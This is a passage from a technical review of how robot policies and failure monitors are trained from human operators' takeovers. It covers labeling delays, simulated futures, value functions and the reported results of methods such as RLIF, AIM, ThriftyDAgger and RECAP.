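where w is the number of past steps they consider and α is their tolerance. A serious error exceeds the tolerance at once, while small ones have to build up.

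The researchers didn't try to calculate α from the log. They asked the person to rate each takeover afterwards on a scale from 1 to 4:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a significant one, for example one that would have caused a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to crash.
4. It had crashed, or the person could no longer prevent it.

The ratings measure lateness, but levels 2 and 3 also require the rater to judge what would have happened without the takeover, which the log alone can't show.

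Training then compares stretches of driving. A network learns a cost for each state and action so that, as often as possible, a stretch that triggered a takeover at level 2 has a higher total cost than one the person tolerated at level 2 or below. Driving that appears equally in both kinds of stretch can't explain the difference, so the network tends to assign higher costs to whatever is peculiar to the stretches before takeovers, and nobody has to mark the frame where the trouble began.

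The method had its largest advantage over HG-DAgger, which only imitates the corrections, on a simulated four-lane highway with human supervisors. Its policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs there, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The rates were 24% and 36% on a roundabout, and 40% and 45% at an intersection, where both methods completed about the same share of turns.

Fixed windows did badly on the highway. The researchers tried EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labeling every state outside the 5-step window as good worked poorly. So did labeling all 30 steps of the longer window as bad, which suggests that that window mixes good and bad driving. They settled on labeling as good only the states more than 30 steps before a takeover, much as ValueFormer leaves out the run-up to a takeover. The EIL policy still failed in every highway run, which they attribute to late takeovers that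 leave risky states among those labeled good.

One experiment measured the harm done by delay itself by training HG-DAgger on equally large sets of early, average and late corrections for a simulated humanoid. Mean reward was 4,165 with early corrections, 3,714 with those of average timing and 3,343 with late ones. A program gave the corrections because the humanoid is too hard for a person to control.

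These experiments trained policies, so they show only indirectly how delay affects a failure predictor. Some of the delay was also part of the experimental design, because supervisors worked toward a target tolerance that rose as the policy improved. Using that target instead of the supervisor's own rating raised the highway failure rate from 34% to 58%. Training the cost function on takeover comparisons alone, without an extra term based on demonstrated actions, produced a policy that failed 99% of the time.

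### MILE: comparing what the person would do with what they expect

*MILE* gives the person a different rule. At each moment they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and they take over if the improvement is worth the effort. If a is the person's own preferred action, the probability of a takeover is

Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c ),

where Q is the value of an action, a′ is the robot's action as the person expects it, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The full model averages this over the actions the person might prefer. It relies on the person's expectation because people usually have to decide before they see what the robot does next.

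The model produces late takeovers because small errors rarely justify the effort of taking over. If that effort is 4, an operator who sees no difference between their own action and the robot's almost never takes over. Once the part begins to tip, the operator's action might be better by 2, so the chance of a takeover is Φ(−2), or 2.3%, in each frame and about 21% over a second. After the jam, the difference might be 3.5, which raises the chance to 31% per frame, and the takeover would follow in about three frames on average.

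MILE trains two networks, one for the policy and one for the person's expectations, to reproduce both the takeovers and the moments when nobody took over. The policy reached 80% success at fitting an octagonal block through a matching hole with a real arm, after four rounds of three corrected runs each. MILE predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network classifier, and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene, in the study with ten participants, who intervened 30–40% of the time.

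The model considers only the current state, so it gives the same probability whether the part jammed a moment ago or three seconds ago. Its developers acknowledge that it doesn't account for people who wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) makes the same simplification in its theory but adds human reaction delay in its experiments. The evidence on stalled progress from Teegavarapu and colleagues also favors models with a memory. They used simulated supervisors to rank six learning algorithms and compared the rankings with results from real people. The supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the real people, while those that reacted to single bad actions or at random matched it less closely. However, ranking six algorithms is easier than identifying when an error happened, and the same model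 often picked moments with no takeover.

### Four labelling methods on the same two takeovers

The insertion with its error at 12.0 s shows how each method would label the frames if the takeover were prompt or late. The soft labels use the delays assumed above.

| Method | Takeover at 12.8 s | Takeover at 15.5 s | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 2-second window | 12 good frames count as failing | 15 bad frames count as normal | Everyone reacts after 2 seconds |
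| 1.5-second shift, run-up left out | 7 good frames count as failing; 35 frames lost | No wrong labels; 35 frames lost | Most delays are between 1.5 and 5 seconds |
| Soft labels | 27 good frames get 0.25 or 0.75 | 27 bad frames get 0.25 or 0.75 | The spread of delays is known and doesn't depend on the error |
| Modelled delay | Little blame before 12.0 s, if the model is right | Blame from 12.0 s, if the model is right | People rate their own lateness well, or the model captures why they wait |

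Leaving out the run-up to a takeover removes most of the wrong labels without requiring anyone to measure a delay, but it also removes frames that a predictor would need to warn early. In the late takeover, 20 of the 35 lost frames show the part already tipping. The predictor isn't trained on these frames, so its scores on them depend on how closely they resemble the frames it was trained on.

Soft labels keep those frames but are hardly more accurate than the fixed window. Their total error, summed over each label's distance from the truth, is 12.75 frames for the prompt takeover and 14.25 for the late one, compared with 12 and 15 for the fixed window. Their advantage is that fewer frames get a confident but wrong label. A quick rating after each takeover, as in the driving experiments, would probably improve any of these methods, because it separates prompt takeovers from late ones before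 anyone chooses a window.

### Showing people what the robot is about to do

Showing people what a robot is about to do can also shorten the delay itself. In *Mirror Eyes*, people stopped a mistaken robot 0.85 seconds earlier on average when its displayed eyes gave more information about its intentions. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PHIL. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace, with colored points that show whether the gripper will open or close. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot follows it.

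The preview covers 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of motion, and updates every half-second. Sirius's operator took 2 seconds to react, which is longer than the preview, so some takeovers will still come after the error. The preview also shows only the gripper's planned path. During an insertion, that path could be straight while the part in the gripper was starting to tip.

PHIL keeps querying the policy during a takeover and records what the robot would have done. It pairs each plan the operator didn't accept with the actions the robot carried out instead from the same position. The policy then learns to prefer those actions to the plan. With five correction episodes per condition, average success rose from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3% with PHIL for one type of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another.

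Earlier takeovers did not consistently improve success by themselves. When Jiang, Jiang and colleagues trained policies by plain imitation, corrections made with the preview led to higher success than ordinary corrections on two tasks, the same on one and lower on another (40% against 48%). When training also used the rejected plans, previewed corrections did better on all four tasks, for example 68% against 36% at folding a towel. Each success rate comes from 25 trials. In a separate test, policies trained on previewed corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements.

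If the operator makes a previewed takeover before the part tips, all 20 frames in a 2-second window are good, and the log contains no pictures of the failure that the predictor is supposed to recognize. Any log that mixes previewed and ordinary takeovers would need to mark the type of each one, since no single window fits both. But the rejected plan shows what the robot was about to do when the person objected, so a predictor that takes the robot's plans as input along with its camera images could learn from it without guessing how long the person took to react.

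## How does a classifier trained on takeovers predict failure ahead of time?

Once the frames before each takeover are labeled, an ordinary classifier can learn to recognize similar frames. On the insertion arm, it would raise an alarm when the part had visibly begun to tip. Warning any earlier requires predicting the robot's future states. Liu and colleagues added this ability to a runtime monitor they described in 2023 and presented in 2024 at ICRA, a robotics conference. The monitor simulates the robot's next ten steps many times and runs the classifier on the simulated states.

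### Simulating the next ten steps

A neural network called the encoder compresses the camera images and joint positions into a list of numbers, the latent state. The policy uses the latent state to choose an action, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from that action and the recent past. The policy then uses the predicted state to choose another action, and the cycle repeats. The simulation can run many futures quickly because it predicts latent states instead of images.

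The simulation also has to allow for more than one outcome. When a part touches the rim of the hole, it may slide in or tip, and a model that predicted only one next state could predict something halfway between the two. The dynamics model is therefore a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes an extra random input z to represent whatever the current state and action don't determine. Each draw of z can give a different next state. The monitor simulates 200 futures of ten steps each, or 2,000 predicted states per decision. Liu and colleagues report that averaging over many futures is less sensitive to prediction noise than relying on one, and gives more consistent results from moment to moment.

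The encoder, policy and dynamics model train together to minimize

L_W = E[ L_policy + L_prediction + L_match ],

where the average runs over recorded steps from state s through action a to the next state s′. L_policy is −log π_θ(a | s), which is ordinary behavior cloning. L_prediction is −log p(s′ | s, a, z), which is small when the model predicts the next state well. During training, z comes from a distribution q(z | s′, s, a) that depends on the actual next state, which isn't available while the robot is running. At run time, z comes from p(z | s, a) instead. L_match is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(q ‖ p), which measures how far apart these two distributions are, so minimizing it makes the random inputs at run time resemble those in training.

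Simulating what happens when nobody steps in comes close to showing whether the policy would have failed without a takeover. But the ten simulated steps cover only a second on the insertion arm, so most simulations end before the run would have succeeded or failed. The classifier that scores them was also trained on takeovers, so it estimates whether the operator would soon have stepped in.

### Why three classes?

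After training the other networks, Liu and colleagues freeze the encoder and train the failure classifier on the latent states it produces. The classifier is an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from one frame to the next, so its output depends on the history of states and actions. It classifies each frame as normal operation, the moments before a takeover, or human control.

If the only classes are "normal" and "failing," neither fits the frames under human control. At frame 199 the arm is pushing a jammed part, and at frame 201 the operator is starting to work it loose, but the camera images are almost identical. Labeling the operator's frames as normal would give these near-identical images opposite labels. Labeling them as failing would mislabel many frames in which the part is going in correctly. With a third class for the operator's frames, the classifier can use the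 arm's movements to tell a repair from a jam. Liu and colleagues say the third class improved accuracy, though they give no figures for a two-class version.

The training loss is cross-entropy,

L_C = −Σ y_i log ŷ_i,

where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_i is the predicted probability of class i. A pre-takeover frame costs 0.69 if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9.

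Liu and colleagues balance the classes when sampling training frames. With a 2-second window, the first insertion run has 230 normal frames, 20 pre-takeover frames and 50 under human control, so a classifier that labeled every frame normal would be right 77% of the time. Balancing keeps the classifier from scoring well that way, but it also inflates the pre-takeover scores. A frame equally typical of all three classes would get a pre-takeover score of one third, although only one frame in 15 belongs to that class. The score is therefore useful for ranking frames but is not the probability of a takeover.

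### From 200 futures to one alarm

The monitor scores each of the 200 simulated futures and flags the current frame if the average score exceeds 0.6. If each future scores 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, more than 120 must be failing. The monitor calls the operator only if it has flagged at least 5 of the last 10 frames.

This last rule suppresses brief false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of normal frames, independently of one another, the chance of five or more flags in the last ten frames would be only about 1 in 16,000. In practice the benefit is smaller, because neighboring frames look alike and the monitor tends to misclassify them together.

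The rule also delays the alarm by at least four frames. In the insertion run, the part tips at frame 180 and the operator takes over at frame 200. Suppose the arm approaches at such a bad angle that, from frame 172 onward, most simulated futures show the part tipping. The alarm then comes at frame 176, 0.4 seconds before the error and 2.4 seconds before the takeover. But if the part tips because of a chance contact that only half the futures reproduce, the average may not pass 0.6 until frame 182. The alarm then comes at frame 186, 0.6 seconds after the error. Simulation helps most when the robot's current motion makes the failure predictable.

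### The novelty detector

The classifier learns only from the kinds of trouble that operators have corrected, so its score for a new problem, such as a screwdriver lying across the hole, could be anything. The monitor therefore checks first whether the predicted states are unfamiliar. It measures the distance from each predicted latent state to the nearest one in the original human demonstrations, averages over the predicted futures, and treats the frame as novel if the result exceeds 0.06. Only frames that are not novel go to the failure classifier, and either detector can lead to a call for help.

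The novelty detector can also miss failures. A slightly tipped part looks much like a straight one, so the distance can stay small while the insertion is going wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the novelty detector picked up coarse differences, while the classifier caught subtle changes at the difficult points of a task.

To test whether both detectors were needed, they ran the monitor with one detector at a time on two simulated tasks, using the same policy throughout. The robot and operator succeeded more often with both detectors than with either alone. But two detectors may also call the operator more often than one, so some of the improvement may come from extra supervision.

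### Three rounds on four tasks

The four tasks were nut assembly and threading in simulation, and coffee pod packing and gear assembly with a real Franka arm. Liu and colleagues ran three deployment rounds on each task, and an operator watched continuously only in the first round.

They compared the monitor with ThriftyDAgger, which calls for help when the policies in an ensemble disagree or the estimated risk is high. On the simulated tasks, they also compared it with PATO, which uses the spread of predicted future states and disagreement between policies, and MoMaRT, which uses the error in reconstructing camera images. They kept the number of interventions similar across methods.

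| Task | Liu and colleagues, round 2 | Liu and colleagues, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 | PATO, round 3 | MoMaRT, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5% | 100% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2% | 98.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5% | 92.5% | 57.5% | – | – |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0% | 82.9% | 70.0% | – | – |

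These are success rates for the robot and operator together, so they depend on the policy as well as the alarms. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger may therefore make Liu and colleagues' alarms look better than they are. Their policy learned from a fully supervised first round. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot decided when to call the operator even in the first round, and the two together succeeded in only 23.1% of that round's runs at coffee pod packing. A better first round gives the policy better data for the next two.

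The simulated comparisons with PATO and MoMaRT are fairer because both methods ran on deployment data that the new monitor had generated. The monitor still outperformed the better of the two by 12.5 percentage points on nut assembly and 18.7 on threading. This is stronger evidence that its alarms were more useful.

Liu and colleagues also measured the return on human effort by dividing the success rate by 1 + H/T, where H is the number of human interventions and T is the total number of time steps. Their method generally scored lower in the first round, when people intervened more, and improved in later rounds. But H doesn't include time spent watching without intervening, which is much of what a robot-gated system is supposed to save.

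### How closely did the alarms match the operator?

To test the alarms separately from the rest of the system, Liu and colleagues had an operator supervise a policy continuously, then ran each predictor on the recordings. They used two measures of agreement:

- **Intersection over union (IOU)** is the number of time steps that both the operator and the predictor mark as failing, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no overlap.
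- **Distance to closest intervention (DCI)** averages the distance from each takeover to the nearest predicted failure and from each predicted failure to the nearest takeover. Lower is better.

| Task | IOU | Best IOU among the other methods | DCI | Best DCI among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 0.279 | 0.153 | 89.1 | 94.7 |
| Threading | 0.317 | 0.078 | 30.1 | 47.1 |
| Coffee pod packing | 0.205 | 0.103 | 37.7 | 47.9 |
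| Gear assembly | 0.255 | 0.197 | 23.5 | 27.9 |

The monitor did best on both measures in all four tasks. However, the test measured agreement with human takeovers, which gave the monitor an advantage because it was the only method trained on them. Policy disagreement in particular can be a poor guide to when people step in. According to Liu and colleagues, it often rises when the gripper opens or closes because the demonstrations differ at those moments. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the paper that introduced AIM, shows a similar mismatch in simulated driving.

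An IOU between 0.205 and 0.317 is still low. If the monitor and the operator marked equally many steps, they would agree on only 34 to 48% of them. Some of that disagreement may be harmless. Suppose the operator's window covers frames 180 to 199 and the monitor flags frames 170 to 189. They share 10 of 30 frames, for an IOU of 0.33, which is better than the monitor achieved on any task. The monitor's warning comes one second earlier, which is what the simulation is for, but the IOU would be the same if it came one second late.

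The average distance on nut assembly is 89.1 steps, and early alarms probably don't explain all of it. In the example, the first flagged frame comes 30 frames before the takeover onset. The larger average on nut assembly suggests that some alarms there had no takeover nearby, or that some takeovers had no alarm.

Agreement with the operator is also a poor guide to which teams succeeded. In the third round, nut assembly had the worst DCI and 100% success, while gear assembly had the best DCI and the lowest success, at 82.9%. The tasks differ in difficulty, and an alarm only has to bring the operator back in time, so it can be early or even unnecessary without causing a failure.

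### How much depends on the operator

A predictor's score in these tests also depends on what the operator does after the alarm. Suppose a robot would fail in 30% of runs without help, and its monitor alerts the operator in time for 90% of those failures. If the operator rescues 95% of the runs flagged in time, the team succeeds in 96% of all runs, compared with 86% if the operator rescues only 60%. That difference is nearly as large as the tested monitor's lead over ThriftyDAgger on gear assembly.

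Liu and colleagues had only one operator per task and acknowledge that their results may not represent other people. Both the training labels and the rescues reflect that person's habits.

The tasks were also slow and forgiving. An operator can usually work a jammed part loose even if the alarm is a second late, but a second is too long to wait when a glass is falling. Liu and colleagues leave faster environments and other kinds of robots to future work. Their results do not show that half a second of warning, or the warning time in simulation, would be enough in those settings.

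*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates alarms by how much the available response can help. It estimates, at points along a robot's run, the chance of success if the robot continues, tries to recover, or stops and resets. Some monitors that did well on conventional measures of detection and timing led to worse decisions, because they triggered interventions that were not worth making at that point. A monitor that works well with a skilled operator may therefore be a poor choice for triggering an automatic reset.

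### Did later systems keep the simulated futures?

Several other systems also predict failure using learned models of how a scene will change, now commonly called world models, and their models are usually larger. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the later fleet system by Liu's group among them. Foresight predicts latent states from the robot's planned actions, making one prediction per plan instead of sampling 200 futures. Its failure detector is trained on the outcome of each run, without takeovers.

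The benefit was modest on some tests. On household tasks that take thousands of steps, Foresight reached an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.72 for the best alternative. On shorter tabletop tasks it scored 0.89, slightly below SAFE's 0.91, although it did better once both methods' alarm thresholds were set. Using information from earlier steps also helped. On real robots, a version that scored each step on its own stayed close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.59, while the full version scored 0.79 to 0.93. Zhang and colleagues also found that predicting latent states worked better than using a video-generating model (0.89 against 0.84), which supports the decision not to simulate images.

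ValueFormer dropped the simulation and relies on its shifted labels for early warning. Even so, Sa and colleagues found that running it beside the policy raised the policy's computing time from 58.6 milliseconds to 100.6 at the 90th percentile, about the limit for smooth control. They restored some margin by cutting the time for each ValueFormer update from 266 milliseconds to about 52. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids an external model, partly because added delay can disturb the robot and push it into unfamiliar states. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) suggests simulating the future only when the policy is uncertain, which would reduce computation but could miss failures in which the policy is confidently wrong.

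The simulation also has to predict failures correctly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) warns that world models can predict success for actions that actually fail. Takeover logs may make this worse, because the operator steps in before the arm has pushed on a jammed part for long, so the dynamics model has few examples of what happens next. The paper's remedy is to retrain world models on alternative actions that have been carried out to check their outcomes. On a real robot, that could mean allowing some of the failures that training on takeovers was meant to avoid. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that a model can match a policy's overall success rate without reproducing how the policy fails or the conditions that make it fail.

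Another problem is that Liu and colleagues' classifier learns from the latent states of recorded frames but has to judge predicted states, which contain the dynamics model's errors. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) avoids this mismatch in a system that predicts spills. Its classifier trains on 16-step sequences in which the model receives the first three frames and predicts the other 13, so the training data contain the same kind of errors as the predictions at run time. The same approach could work with takeover labels if the predicted sequence stays close enough to the recorded one for the labels to remain correct.

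It is still unclear how much the 200 simulated futures contributed to the 2023 results. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher team success to timelier calls from the dynamics model, but every version in their test of the two detectors used the simulation. The classifier also learned from frames before each takeover, which could provide some early warning without simulation. Running the same classifier on the current frame alone would separate the effect of the simulation from that of the training frames.

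## How can takeovers train a value function instead of a classifier?

The runtime monitor of Liu and colleagues simulates the next ten steps at every frame. A value function doesn't need this simulation because it learns during training to estimate, from the current state, the total reward still to come. If the only reward is a penalty of 1 each time an operator takes over, states that tend to lead to a takeover get low values well before it happens, and nobody has to choose a window of frames to label.

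### How the penalty spreads backward

With r_t as the reward at step t, the value of a state is

V(s_t) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … ],

where the average runs over what may happen next. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything after the first term equals γ times the value of the next state, so V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]. The Bellman update turns this into a training rule. After each recorded step from s to s′, it moves the estimate of V(s) toward r + γV(s′). (A Q-function is the same quantity for a state and a particular first action.)

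In the first insertion run, the operator takes over at frame 200, so the step out of frame 199 has a reward of −1 and every other step has 0. Suppose all value estimates start at 0 and γ is 0.99. The updates pull the value of frame 199 to −1. The value of frame 198 then goes to 0.99 × −1, or −0.99, and that of frame 197 to about −0.98. At frame 169, 30 steps before frame 199, the value is −0.99³⁰, or about −0.74.

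| Frame | What the arm is doing | Fixed 2-second window | Discounted penalty from this run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Approaching the hole | Normal | −0.37 |
| 169 | Approaching the hole | Normal | −0.74 |
| 179 | About to tip the part | Normal | −0.82 |
| 180 | Tipping the part | Failing | −0.83 |
| 190 | Jamming it against the rim | Failing | −0.91 |
| 199 | Still pushing | Failing | −1.00 |

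The fixed window is better for this run alone because it happens to start just as the part tips, while the discounted penalty is almost as large during the approach as during the jam. The value function improves when it learns from many runs. Suppose the part tips in 75 of 1,000 insertions, and in 60 of those the operator takes over 20 frames later. The approach leads to a takeover only 6% of the time, so its value just before tipping averages about −0.05. A tipped part leads to a takeover 80% of the time, so its value is about −0.66. The value function therefore learns to drop sharply when the part tips, without anyone labeling that moment.

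The discounted penalty helps most with slow failures. Operators take 3.5 seconds to react to the gradual tilt, so the 2-second window misses the start of the tilt, but the penalty gives the first tilting frame a value of −0.71.

The discount, like a window, still has to suit the robot. At 0.99, the blame halves with every 69 steps before the takeover, which is 6.9 seconds at ten frames a second but only 1.4 seconds at fifty. The value is harder to interpret than a probability. A value of −0.66 could mean a 66% chance of a takeover on the next step or a certain takeover 41 steps later. In a run with two takeovers, the value can also fall below −1.

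### RLIF: learning from when people step in

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this penalty to train the robot's policy. It gives a reward of −1 to the last robot action before each takeover and 0 to everything else, then applies reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. The policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers instead of copying the operator.

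This matters when the operator's corrections are poor. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while a car trained to avoid takeovers can learn not to get that close. The corrections can be bad as long as the driver steps in at the right times.

Luo and colleagues make that condition precise with a simulated supervisor who has one policy for acting and a separate value function, Q_ref, for judging. The supervisor takes over with probability β, for example 0.95, if

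Q_ref(s, a_expert) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ,

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. The tolerance δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the supervisor objects.

They tested the method in simulation on a hand turning a pen and on two walking robots, with supervisors of varying skill. The results were clearest with the weakest supervisors. The pen scores below are success rates, and the walking scores are on a scale where 100 is the reference expert's performance.

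| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers timed by value | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker | About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | About 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

Randomly timed takeovers did much worse, so the moment of a takeover carries information that the correction doesn't. But these supervisors were bad only at acting, because their judgment came from a value function trained on data from a very strong expert. When Luo and colleagues used a mediocre expert's data instead, the result for the weakest walker supervisor fell from 102.9 to 66.8, and with a poor expert's data it fell to 33.6.

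Their theory has the same structure. It bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by

min(shortfall of the judge, shortfall of the actor) + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with them. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the actor's shortfall, so RLIF has the advantage when the supervisor judges better than they act.

Real people may not react to single bad actions as the simulated supervisor does. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tend to follow stalled progress instead. Discounting makes RLIF more tolerant of this, because the penalty also reaches the earlier actions that caused the stall. Discounting can't help if people step in for reasons unrelated to how well the robot is doing.

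A human operator supplied the takeovers in two tests on a real arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test runs. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 19 of 20 test runs. Each run lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds, so even the first frame received at least 61% of a penalty given at the end. Over such short runs, the discount does little to show where the trouble began. Most of that information has to come from comparing runs that ended in a takeover with runs that didn't.

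### AIM: a value that asks for help

In RLIF, a person has to watch the robot throughout. AIM, the method in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, uses a similar value function to decide when to call the person. It reverses RLIF's sign, so actions that would make the person step in get high values. The person supervises the first one or two runs and takes over as needed. After that, the robot asks for help when the value is high.

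AIM takes its training labels from the states where the person was in control. In each of these states, it assigns −1 to the person's action. It also computes the action the current policy would take, and assigns +1 to that action if it differs from the person's by more than a set amount. A Bellman-style update with no reward term then carries these labels back to earlier states, including ones where nobody intervened. As the policy comes to agree with the person, fewer of its actions receive +1 and the values fall.

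The robot calls for help when the value exceeds the 95th percentile of the values of states it has already visited. It takes control back when its proposed action is close enough to the person's. The percentile needs no tuning for each task, but 5% of the past states always lie above it, even if the policy has become good everywhere. Requests become rarer only if the robot's new states have lower values than its old ones.

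In simulated driving, with 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of test runs, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger's and 58% for ThriftyDAgger's. In a grid world where the agent must find its way through four rooms, AIM reached 63% and ThriftyDAgger 42%. Without carrying the labels backward, AIM's success rate in the driving test dropped to 57%. A version that treated the labels as rewards, as RLIF does, reached 61%.

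The supervisor in all of these tests was a trained neural network, not a person. In the first runs, it took over whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than a threshold, which is the same rule AIM uses to create its labels. The experiments therefore show that AIM can learn a rule already built into its labels, but they give little reason to expect that it would learn a person's rule. For example, an operator who waits to see whether a jammed part frees itself doesn't follow the threshold rule.

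### ThriftyDAgger: risk from task outcomes

*ThriftyDAgger* estimates risk from a task reward, which is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The Bellman update trains a function Q to estimate the discounted probability of reaching the goal, and risk is 1 − Q. Frames under human control also help train Q, but the takeover itself adds no penalty to the state in which it happened.

The user sets a budget for help, such as 1% of time steps, and the system picks the risk threshold that past states exceeded that often. It sets a threshold for its novelty score the same way. The robot regains control only when its action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

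In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, the final policy succeeded unaided in 73 of 100 runs, against 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either the risk score or the novelty score reduced the 73 successes to 49. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, the policy succeeded unaided in 12 of 15 runs, against 10 for HG-DAgger. In the ten-participant study, which used three simulated robots, the fleet completed 9.2 tasks on average, against 5.1 under HG-DAgger.

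When Liu and colleagues ran this Q as a failure score on their own tasks, however, they noticed that its values rise as the robot makes progress. A fixed threshold therefore gives too many false alarms early in a run and misses failures near the end.

Discounting alone could cause this. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a flawless insertion takes 300 frames. At the start, Q is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the risk is 0.95. Ten frames before the end, a run with a 50% chance of success has a Q of 0.45 and a risk of 0.55. A threshold of 0.6 would flag the flawless run but not the one that is as likely to fail as to succeed.

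A threshold that changes over the run, like the one in SAFE, would help if all runs progressed at a similar speed. A penalty for takeovers largely avoids the problem, because a run that is unlikely to need help has a value close to 0 throughout. The penalty therefore works better with a fixed threshold, but unlike ThriftyDAgger's outcome-based reward, it also reproduces the operator's mistakes.

### UniIntervene++: choosing the response as well as the moment

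A call for help is useful only if the help improves the outcome. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, train an agent that compares the available responses directly. At each decision, it gives control to one of three controllers:

- the policy that the robot is learning
- trajectory correction, which steers the gripper back to a point on a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, which combines preset movements with estimates of where the objects are

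After the chosen controller runs for k steps, the agent updates the value of that choice toward R + γᵏQ. R is the task reward from those steps, minus penalties for using help and for taking a long time, and Q is the estimated value of the best next choice. The agent gives control to a helper when a helper has the highest value and returns it to the policy when the policy does.

Early in training, a preset program beats the untrained policy, so such an agent might keep choosing the program and never discover that the policy has improved. To prevent this, the agent regularly sets aside a period when only the policy may act, and it lengthens that period after repeated good progress.

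A person can still take over for safety, and their actions become training data for the policy. But human takeover isn't one of the three choices and carries no penalty, so this agent learns when to intervene from the task and not from people's decisions.

Lin and colleagues ran all their experiments on one real arm. Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the final policies trained with UniIntervene++ succeeded in 89.67% of runs. The best alternatives reached 83.67%. One of them was HIL-SERL, in which a human operator makes all the corrections. The operator controlled the arm for 54.03% of training steps with HIL-SERL, compared with 0.77% with UniIntervene++.

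A helper program or a person still controlled the robot for 56.04% of training steps, so the system mainly replaced the operator with programs. The quality of those programs mattered more than learning when to use them. Success fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy. When they kept all three controllers but picked among them with fixed probabilities, success fell only from 88.33% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on the other.

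### RECAP: a value that predicts time to success

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence train a value function on far more data. Their method, RECAP, improves a vision-language-action policy using demonstrations, the robot's own runs and expert takeovers.

Their value function predicts the number of steps until the task succeeds, scaled so that 0 means success and values near −1 mean that success is a long way off. Much like progress models that learn without takeovers, it uses no takeover penalty or discount. For every frame, the network learns to predict the total reward that followed in that recording, rather than using the Bellman update. It gives a probability for each of 201 ranges of total reward.

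RECAP then uses the value function to grade actions. The robot did better than expected if the reward over the next few steps, plus the value at the end of them, is higher than the value predicted at the start. The policy is trained on actions labeled by whether they were among the better ones, so that it can later produce the better kind. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

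Because the data include rescued runs, this value could understate trouble, like any predictor trained on the outcomes of supervised runs. In the first insertion run, the part is jammed at frame 195, but the operator rescues the run and it succeeds at frame 300, so 105 steps remain. In a smooth run that ends at frame 250, 55 steps remain at frame 195. If the maximum length is 600 frames, the two values are −0.18 and −0.09, a small difference for a jam that might have broken the part. Understating trouble in this way doesn't prevent the value from being useful for improving a policy, but an alarm has to detect that the robot needs a rescue.

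### Has anyone used these values as alarms?

Amin and colleagues say their value function can detect failures. They illustrate this with plots of one successful and one unsuccessful episode, in which the value drops when the robot makes a mistake. Two episodes are too few to show how often the value also drops when nothing is wrong. Wan and colleagues' survey lists RECAP among the models that judge task success and execution quality, not among those that predict failure.

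Other systems act on a value. AIM calls for help when its value is high, and UniIntervene, the predecessor of UniIntervene++, starts a recovery when its value keeps falling. Lin and colleagues found that UniIntervene matched HIL-SERL's success rate with about a third as much human control. These comparisons measure the trained policy and the human effort, but not the trigger's recall, false-positive rate or lead time before a failure.

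Liu and colleagues included ThriftyDAgger when they compared alarms with an operator's takeovers, but ThriftyDAgger's risk score is trained on outcomes and used alongside a novelty score. ValueFormer's alarms come from its failure score, not its progress value. Neither result shows how well a value function trained on takeover penalties would work as an alarm.

RLIF already learns such a value function while training the policy. Comparing it with a fixed-window classifier trained on the same data would show whether the value function warns of slow failures earlier at the same false-alarm rate. The two should be compared on new, fully supervised runs.

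## What has been learned from takeovers of cars and sidewalk robots?

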